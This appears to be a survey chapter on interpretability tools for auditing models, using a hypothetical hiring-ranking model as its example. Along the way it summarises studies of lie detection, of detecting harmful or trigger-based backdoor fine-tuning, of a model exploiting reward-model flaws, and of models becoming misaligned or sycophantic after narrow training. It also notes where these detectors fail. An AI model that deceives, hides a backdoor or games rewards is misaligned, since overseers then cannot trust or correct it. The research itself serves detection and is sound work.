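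Auditors usually choose the last token in the prompt, because the model computes its answer there and can draw on the whole prompt. An auditor who isn't sure the information reaches this position can use every token instead, but then has to combine the results. Averaging weakens any signal that appears at only a few tokens. If a feature has a strength of 10 at five tokens and 0 at the other 495, its average is 0.1.

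Sampling tokens at random can miss a signal that appears in only a few tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined activations at 50 random tokens of each response for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, this method detected the suspicion less often than the model stated it openly, because the statement took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. If a statement occupies 30 tokens out of 3,000, a random sample of 50 misses it about 60% of the time. But even the tokens next to the statement showed no sign of the suspicion, so a larger sample might not have solved the problem.

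### How many layers an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what each additional layer contributes. One of their tasks was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. It could also receive a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, and then hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the reply's tokens and compressed them to 256 numbers.

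The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply, with 0.5 being chance. On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts with none gave 0.90. Using 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although scores for the Mistral model kept improving with layers further from the output.

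For this task, then, an auditor gains more from access to one layer than from thirty times as much data. The experiment doesn't show that the last layer is the best choice, because the researchers always added layers in the same order. A middle layer might have done just as well on its own.

The high scores also apply only to the kind of lie in the training data. With all the data and layers, the average fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others. The probe for Llama did no better than chance on one of these, in which the model gave a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. Adding layers sometimes lowered the scores on other kinds of lie, perhaps because it helped the probe learn details of the original task.

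The number of layers an audit needs also depends on its purpose. Goyal and colleagues trained small classifiers with five inputs and tried to detect when a developer had reported a classifier's response to a different input. Adding the middle layer raised the AUROC by almost nothing, but then adding the hidden layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05. In another task, they estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries usually reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. To measure the gap between men's and women's scores in the ranking model, the auditor should probably collect more résumés first, though she needs the layers to explain the gap.

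A second result concerns parameters instead of activations. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried to detect whether somebody had fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. Their method, TRACE, subtracts the parameters of a trusted original model from those of the fine-tuned one. It then approximates the difference $\Delta W$ as a mixture of two reference updates:

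$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the average update from training on harmful compliance, and $\mu_N$ is the average from harmless training, half of it on refusals and half on ordinary tasks. The coefficients $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_N$ cannot be negative. If the best fit has $\gamma_C = 0.3$ and $\gamma_N = 0.9$, the score $s_H$ is 0.25. Models trained on a larger share of harmful examples should get higher scores, but the score is not an estimate of that share.

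The score rose closely with the share of harmful examples in all four of the main test models. With every layer included, the rank correlation between the two was 0.988 to 0.992. With an evenly spaced quarter of the layers, it was 0.968 to 0.987. A quarter taken from the middle did slightly better, at 0.983 to 0.990, and consistently beat a quarter taken from the early layers.

An auditor looking for this kind of fine-tuning could therefore skip three layers out of four. But the training had modified attention matrices in every layer, so the evidence could appear throughout the network. An auditor who samples layers might miss a behaviour that depends on a few components in one layer. The method also works poorly on changes that its references don't represent. When Bao and colleagues trained models to produce toxic text after a trigger word, the AUROC was 0.232, well below chance. It rose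 to 0.721 after they added references trained on the same kind of attack.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the company fine-tuned a public model on its own hiring decisions, the auditor can compare the two versions and examine what changed. She doesn't need to know in advance what the fine-tuning did. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe a procedure with two steps, which OpenAI had used to study a model that became broadly misaligned after narrow training:

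1. Measure the activations of the SAE features in both models, and select the features that differ most.
2. Steer with each selected feature, sample many completions, and have a language model grade them for the unexpected behaviour.

The first step makes the second practical. If the auditor needs 100 completions to judge one feature, judging all two million features would take 200 million completions, while judging a selection of 100 would take 10,000.

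But Dupre la Tour and Mossing object that the features that changed most need not cause the behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning makes features for job titles and résumé headings much more active, and a feature for employment gaps only slightly more active. If later layers now count the employment-gap feature heavily against an applicant, it affects the ranking most but may not be selected. Steering can rule out irrelevant features that were selected, but it can't recover a relevant one that wasn't. The problem should be worse after broad fine-tuning, which changes many features for unrelated reasons. In OpenAI's own comparison, selecting features by attribution worked better.

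Comparison does have one advantage over that attribution method. It shows increases that are the same on every prompt, which attribution cancels out by subtracting the fine-tuned model's own average.

The auditor also needs a suitable earlier model. Even if the company provides one, she can't use the comparison to find a bias that both versions share. If the public model already associated women's names with lower competence and the fine-tuning left this unchanged, the relevant features would not stand out in the comparison.

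Comparing the two models at a fixed layer and token can take very little compute, with some loss of accuracy. Bao and colleagues tested a detector called CANARY, which compares activations at the middle layer and the last token on 30 fixed prompts. Its average AUROC for harmful fine-tuning was between 0.66 and 0.73 in four settings, against 0.91 to 1.00 for TRACE. This test somewhat favours TRACE, because only TRACE had examples of harmful fine-tuning as references. The researchers also had to rebuild CANARY from its published description.

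### Activation oracles

Someone still has to label SAE features. An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation as part of its prompt and answers questions about it in ordinary language. The auditor could give it the ranking model's activation at the last token and ask, "What does the model think of this applicant?"

Researchers usually train an oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the activation comes from a conversation in which the assistant was told to talk about quantum mechanics, and the question is how the assistant engages the user. Researchers can also train an oracle to reproduce the text before an activation, which requires no hand-written answers. An oracle can learn to read several layers, with the prompt stating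 which layer an activation came from, so the auditor still has to choose which activations to submit.

The wording of a question can mislead an oracle. If the auditor asks whether the applicant is a woman, the oracle may guess from the wording and make little use of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When one oracle was asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

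An oracle can also draw conclusions that the audited model never drew. The ranking model's activation might encode that the applicant played for a women's hockey team, even though the model had not used this to infer her sex. A capable oracle could make the inference itself and answer "female". A linear probe is much less likely to do this, because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's values.

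### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without being asked a question. It resembles an SAE, except that a passage of text takes the place of the list of features. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the audited one. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation $z$. The second, the reconstructor, uses only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It receives the explanation and produces an estimate of the activation. Training minimises

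$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs in two stages:

1. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets, describing what a language model would need to track in order to predict the next words. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries.
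2. They sampled explanations from the verbalizer and rewarded it, by reinforcement learning, for those that allowed an accurate reconstruction. At the same time, they trained the reconstructor to reduce its error.

The first stage explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished NLAs explained 60% to 80%. The researchers skipped the first stage in some early runs, and a few of these produced garbled text that still improved reconstruction. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also helps keep the explanations readable.

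The training objective doesn't reward true statements, so the two models could in principle develop a code in which words don't have their ordinary meaning. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

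The explanations still contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about a passage's general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

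An auditor can discard an explanation's obvious mistakes by comparing it with the prompt, but this doesn't work for statements about the model's reasoning. If an explanation of the ranking model includes "doubts about the applicant's commitment", she has a hypothesis to test by other means.

An auditor may accept that uncertainty because an NLA can suggest a hypothesis she would not have formed. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data. They argue that these explanations are better evidence than an oracle's answer to a question about Russian, because the question itself could have suggested that answer.

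Most of their NLAs read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and the choice of layer affects what an auditor can find. For a test model trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, they instead used a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier research had located a relevant feature. The output of an NLA at the later layer included some of the model's specific habits but not the connection with reward models.

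Examining everything instead of choosing targets is hard because it takes so much compute. An explanation takes about 500 tokens, so describing one layer at every position of a 1,000-token prompt would produce about half a million tokens. Each of these NLAs also reads only one layer, and the second training stage for a 27-billion-parameter model took 1.5 days on sixteen H100s.

### Editing an explanation

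An NLA can also turn text back into an activation, so an auditor can edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and explanations at the line break already mentioned that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and steered with the difference $\Delta$:

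$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were incoherent.

Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have used the wrong layer, and that the planned rhyme may have more effect at another. The plan may also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. This supports the wrong-layer explanation, but the two models differ in other ways. Trying several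 layers in Opus 4.6 would be a better test.

Adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that did not name the answer. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random direction. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

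### A shared workspace

Choosing a layer and direction would be easier if models kept their most important intermediate conclusions in a common format. Gurnee and colleagues claim that they do. They borrow the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a small amount of information that the brain makes available to many specialised processes at once. They argue that the representations a language model could put into words play a similar role. Many parts of the network write to them and read from them, while most other processing takes place outside this workspace.

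To find these representations, they use the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of gradients, which here describes how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final stream at the same or a later position $t'$. They average it over positions and 1,000 varied prompts, then apply the usual unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

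The lens produces a ranked list of words that an activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later. Like attribution, it uses gradients, but the researchers compute it once for each layer, and an auditor can then apply it to any prompt without choosing an output. Averaging across prompts removes effects peculiar to one prompt. Each token in the vocabulary gets a direction at every layer, and the proposed workspace, called the J-space, consists of the activations that can be formed by adding a few of these directions together.

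Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* at Anthropic's invitation. They report that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer and holds about 25 active concepts. Many of these concepts overlap, and later analyses suggest that the J-space holds about six separate ideas at a time.

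One experiment suggests what the J-space controls. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked about the language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the country's former currency. But it still wrote in Spanish when it continued the passage. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space representations, the model kept most of its basic abilities but did worse on tasks that required flexible reasoning.

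If the claim holds, an auditor could focus on a band of middle layers and a few word directions at each token. The lens's output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next token. In the ranking model, she could read the lists from the layers in between and look for words such as "female" or "maternity". If she found one, she could swap it for another word and see whether the score changed. She would not need a separate probe for each variable or a suspicious rejection.

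The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, although Nanda, in Dehaene and colleagues' collection, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only single-token concepts, so "employment gap" would not have its own direction.

Even a perfect lens would leave out automatic processing. In the Spanish passage, the model's choice of language depended on information that the swap did not affect. A ranking model that answers "Yes" or "No" without written reasoning might also lower women's scores automatically, so an auditor who found no words related to sex in the workspace could not conclude that the model ignores the applicant's sex.

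## Whether changing a traced target changes the behaviour

An auditor can test a target by changing it and observing how the model's behaviour changes, if at all. If she chose the last position at layer 35 using a probe, or one head using an attribution score, this is an independent check, because neither method involves changing anything. A replacement test already involves a change, but its result may not predict the effect of a different change, such as rewriting the parameters at the same place.

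### A full node with no effect and an empty node with a large one

Venkatesh and colleagues give two counterexamples showing that measuring information flow cannot by itself establish whether changing a neuron will change the network's behaviour. In the first, a neuron's activation is strongly correlated with the applicant's sex, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The neuron can have the maximum possible information flow, yet deleting it does not change the network's output.

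In the second, a neuron that carries no information about a variable $M$ controls whether $M$ reaches the output. Suppose one neuron carries $M$, which is 0 or 1, and another carries $W$, an independent variable that is 0 or −2 with equal probability. The next neuron adds the two and turns negative sums into zero, so the output is $\max(0, M + W)$.

| $M$ | $W$ | Output | Output after deleting $W$ |
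|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

$W$ carries no information about $M$ by itself and adds none to what the other neuron carries, so its flow is zero. But deleting it raises the output's information about $M$ from 0.31 bits to 1 bit. In the ranking model, a neuron that detects junior jobs might switch off the effect of sex for those jobs. If equal numbers of men and women applied for every job, a probe for sex would not find this neuron, and deleting it would make the bias worse.

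### Pruning small networks

Theory doesn't guarantee that changing a traced target changes the behaviour, so Venkatesh and colleagues tested this by experiment. They trained 100 small networks on the same synthetic data, each from different random starting weights. Each network had three inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, and predicted a binary class. Two of the inputs revealed the class only for members of one group, so a network that relied on them treated the groups differently. The third input was equally informative for both groups.

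The researchers estimated how much information about the class and group membership flowed along each connection. Then they deleted the connections one at a time and measured the change in accuracy and in bias, which they defined as how well someone could guess the group from the output. They did the same with networks trained on census data and on handwritten digits. In the table, a negative correlation means that deleting connections with larger flows tended to cause larger falls in accuracy or bias.

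| Network | Class flow and accuracy, layer by layer | Group flow and bias, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census data, small | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census data, larger | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

In the smaller networks, the link is only partial. A correlation of −0.47 explains 22% of the variance, and even the strongest, −0.77, explains only 59%. The correlations are much weaker in the last layer of these networks than in the first, probably because the two outputs encode the same binary answer, so cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact. In the digits network, every correlation in the expected direction explains less than 4% of the variance. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection has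 little effect in a network that large, and language models are far larger.

Information flow was more useful for choosing a set of neurons and connections to weaken together. Venkatesh and colleagues ranked neurons and connections by the ratio of group information to class information, and gradually reduced the weights of those at the top. On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2. When they ranked by the opposite ratio as a control, accuracy eventually fell while bias rose. On the census data, pruning at random gave results between those of the two rankings. The digits network followed the same trend, although it took more pruning. An auditor could therefore use these measurements to draw up a shortlist, but should not expect the order within it to mean much. The researchers say they have not tested the method rigorously enough for use on real systems.

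### Erasing a property from BERT

The auditor can erase one property from a language model's activation instead of deleting whole neurons. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed this test in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common class. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

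Removing any large set of directions can do damage, so one control removed an equal number of random directions. A second control supplied the erased property as an extra input and retrained the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasing it | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
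| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

(BERT started from about 94%. That is high because, in this version of the test, it could see the word it had to predict.)

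Probes identified phrase boundaries far better than guessing, which would score about 59%, but erasing the boundaries did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can detect a property that can be erased without harm. Elazar and colleagues took these measurements just before the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

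The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. The procedure removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties, and random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. For grammatical relations, accuracy was 4.7% after random removal and 8.7% after targeted removal.

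They then tried two gentler ways of erasing information about grammatical relations. Mean projection finds one direction per class by subtracting averages, so it needed 41 directions for the 41 relations. Removing these lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave 86.8%, against 93.7% for its random control. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the estimated loss is 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with the original 87.

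The ranking model should be an easier case. Sex has two classes in the auditor's sample, so mean projection removes only one direction out of 8,192. She could erase that direction at layer 35, check whether the gap between men's and women's scores shrinks, and repeat the test with random directions. If the gap stayed the same, the result would still be ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, warns that erasure can leave some information behind or disturb other concepts. A later layer might also use non-linear information about sex that linear erasure misses.

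### From a probe's direction to the features behind it

Researchers have also applied the same test to recent language models, looking at properties that auditors care about more. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The model read factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively, and replied "True" or "False". The researchers ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False". The top 200 features on the two lists had only 22 in common. That is well above the two or three expected by chance, but the probe and the output still mostly depend on different features.

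Ablating 16 features that were high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating the same number of features from the probe's list alone changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the results were closer, at 12% for features high on both lists and 8.5% for features from the probe's list alone. Ablating features from the probe's list did change the probe's own output, as expected.

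The effect is weak partly because a probe can give a large weight to a feature that is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by weight and activation together, ablating them changed 17.6% of the answers, more than ablating the 16 features from both lists did. This selection did not use the model's output. An auditor who wants to know which features a probe relies on should therefore consider their activations before giving up on the probe.

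Even the effective features did not control honesty. In one test, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more accurate. Someone who saw only the number of changed answers might have reported that these features make the model lie.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the language model Minerva-7B could detect falsehoods, most easily about a third of the way through the network. But ablation based on the probe changed the output in only three cases, the same number as a control that used an unrelated token. Interventions based on the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words an activation tends to produce, worked much better.

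Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the features that best predict a behaviour are not the ones that best steer it. They tried to make four language models mention chosen topics in response to open-ended prompts. For simple topics, directions taken from the unembedding matrix worked better than probes or SAE features. They suspect that the probes had learned accidental correlations and that many SAE features were mislabelled. Interventions also tended to make the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt often worked better. The prompting result matters to a developer who wants to control a model, but mislabelled features are a greater concern for an auditor who wants to explain one. She may steer with a feature labelled "employment gap", see no effect, and conclude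 that employment gaps don't influence the model, when the feature actually represents something else.

### Steering with features chosen by attribution

Attribution should do better on this kind of test because it estimates an effect on the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared it with a simpler rule in their two case studies at OpenAI. They studied the model trained on inaccurate health information (35 pairs of completions) and the model that endorsed users' beliefs too readily (148 pairs). In each case, attribution had selected 100 features, and the simpler rule selected the 100 whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one.

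They steered with every feature on both lists, suppressing it in the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour became rarer and strengthening it in the well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the completions. In both case studies and in both directions, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour than features on the other list, and the average change was larger.

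The feature that ranked first by attribution in both case studies was also the most effective at producing either behaviour. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. The words it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The passages that activate it most are political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive and extreme text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

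Bad advice and excessive agreement unexpectedly share a feature. Perhaps both models had moved towards a more extreme way of writing, which led to both problems. Alternatively, strong steering may make any answer so inflammatory that a grader marks it down under either set of criteria. The attribution scores are some evidence against the second explanation, because they came from completions that the models wrote without steering.

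### What could have caused an answer and what did

Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the feature produced it in the original run. The evidence is especially weak when the feature is strengthened in the well-behaved model, which had not shown the behaviour. The added amount may be larger than any real prompt would produce, and it could work through a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe.

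Suppressing a feature in the model that misbehaved addresses the original question more directly, but it can also mislead. If a feature has a strength of 2 and the auditor subtracts 10, she removes the feature and also pushes the activation 8 units in the opposite direction. With the provocative feature, this might make the model calmer, which might prevent the bad answer even if provocation had not contributed to it.

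Attribution supplies some of the missing evidence, because a feature scores high only if it was unusually strong on the prompt being analysed. But the score is a linear estimate, and a successful steering experiment does not confirm that estimate for the original prompts.

A more direct test is practical once attribution has shortened the list. The auditor can run an original prompt with one selected feature set to its average value, then recompute the probability of the original completion. With 100 features and 35 pairs, this takes 7,000 forward passes, or about two hours at one second each. The results would show whether those completions depended on the feature at its natural strength. The auditor can then use steering to find out whether the feature has a similar effect elsewhere.

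### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Researchers who use replacement tests have faced a different problem, which began with attempts to find where a language model recalls facts. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

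1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token over a few neighbouring layers. Record how much of the probability returns.

This is a sufficiency test, like any patch that restores clean activations. On average, the largest effects came from MLP blocks in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues used this result to design ROME, which edits one matrix in such a block so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different city. ROME worked very well, which appeared to confirm that these blocks stored the facts.

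Hase and colleagues examined whether tracing a particular fact predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They traced each fact, edited it at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

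where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

Tracing was nearly useless for predicting how well an edit would work. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method make their edits, but those edits succeeded anyway. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

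The tracing effect added little to predictions of editing success, even when the choice of layer mattered. ROME alone would be a weak test of this, because its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to force the right answer on a prompt with noise added, which closely resembles tracing itself. The main result also held for another model, another dataset and a version of tracing that sets activations to zero.

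Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong, since it correctly pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Their explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model originally stored the fact in that layer, although many earlier papers had used edits to confirm such claims.

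Later work suggests that the answer depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers. An inaccurate trace does not seem to explain the difference, since gradient-based attribution and knocking out MLP blocks agreed closely with the trace in both models. LLaDA's result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages for whole layers, whereas they tried to predict editing success for individual facts.

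### Sign errors in five models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ask the same question about steering. They study calculations in which a language model's only error is one wrong plus or minus sign. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of a single minus sign. The researchers replayed each model's own solution up to the sign. After every layer, they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream and recorded how much higher the written sign scored than the other. Then they subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that had contributed most to this gap.

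| Model | Determinant errors with the largest lead in the last quarter of layers | Minus errors flipped, determinants | Minus errors flipped, integration by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |

A random direction of the same size flipped the sign only once in 923 attempts, so the effects are specific to the minus direction. Phi-4 has the most consistent location of the five models, but its behaviour hardly changes. About 15 of its layers contribute to the sign, which typically has a very large lead of 17.8 logits. Replacing the contributions of the top 15 layers with their averages reduced that lead by only 1.3 logits.

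The finding weakens the case for replacement tests less than the paper's title suggests. The researchers located the decision by observation in the last quarter of the layers, which is 20 layers in an 80-layer model. When they removed the direction from five selected layers at once, the lead fell sharply in Llama but barely moved in Phi-4. An auditor who ran this test first would have known that Phi-4's selected layers were not necessary for the sign. Mistral is harder to interpret, because the same removal had almost no effect, yet steering still flipped 76% of the errors in integration by parts. Steering also broke most of the correct plus signs, so its effect was strong but imprecise.

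Agarwal and colleagues propose that layers which always push towards a minus sign are easier to steer than layers which reinforce whatever sign the model has already chosen. Their results don't fit this well, because Llama's layers are of the reinforcing kind, yet Llama responded most strongly in integration by parts. Redundancy, of the kind seen in self-repair, and the size of the lead seem to explain Phi-4's results better.

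The direction was also related more to minus signs than to errors. In Llama, the same subtraction made 95% of the correct minus signs in determinants wrong. If the auditor's gender direction behaved like this, removing it might correct some applicants' scores and distort others'. She would notice the distortion only if she also tested résumés the model had ranked properly.

### Where a behaviour is computed and where it can be changed

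Suppose an MLP block at layer 30 of the ranking model lowers the logit difference by 0.9 whenever the applicant is a woman. The company could remove the gap by altering that block, or by fine-tuning layer 60 to add 0.9 whenever the name is a woman's. Either change might make the average scores of men and women equal, but after the second, the model uses sex in two places. If layer 30 also responds to mentions of a women's hockey team and layer 60 responds only to names, an applicant who lists such a team and has an ambiguous first name would still lose 0.9.

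It may also be possible to change a behaviour at a site much smaller than the mechanism that computes it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a model that tracks a state through a sequence of steps. One or two directions held the state, and editing them redirected the rest of the computation. In one version of the task, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the measured effect. In another, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for 69%.

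An auditor who has to explain a rejection, or decide whether the model uses the applicant's sex, needs to know where the behaviour is computed. The editing results mean she can't confirm her trace just by checking whether an edit changes the behaviour, though they don't show that the trace is wrong. An edit may work because it overrides the real mechanism, or fail because it leaves a redundant part of that mechanism in place. Changes that stay close to a normal run, such as inserting the activation from a closely matched résumé, give better evidence because they alter what the model was already computing and leave the rest unchanged.

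If the auditor also has to recommend a repair, she needs to know where the behaviour can be changed, which a trace can't reliably show. A small trial is more informative. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compares several ways to predict whether steering will change one behaviour without disturbing others. Knowing where the information was located helped little, while the model's response to weak steering best predicted its response to stronger steering. For the ranking model, the auditor could try a weak version of each proposed repair on a few hundred résumés and measure the gap between men and women and the scores that should stay the same.

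## How accurately tracing methods find the components that matter

Before relying on a tracing method, an auditor can look at how it performed on tasks where researchers could check the result. Some researchers run the circuit the method selected on its own and measure how closely it behaves like the whole network. Others test the method on a network they built or trained to contain a particular circuit, so they already know which components it should find.

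### Scoring circuits of every size

To run a circuit on its own, researchers ablate everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduce the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

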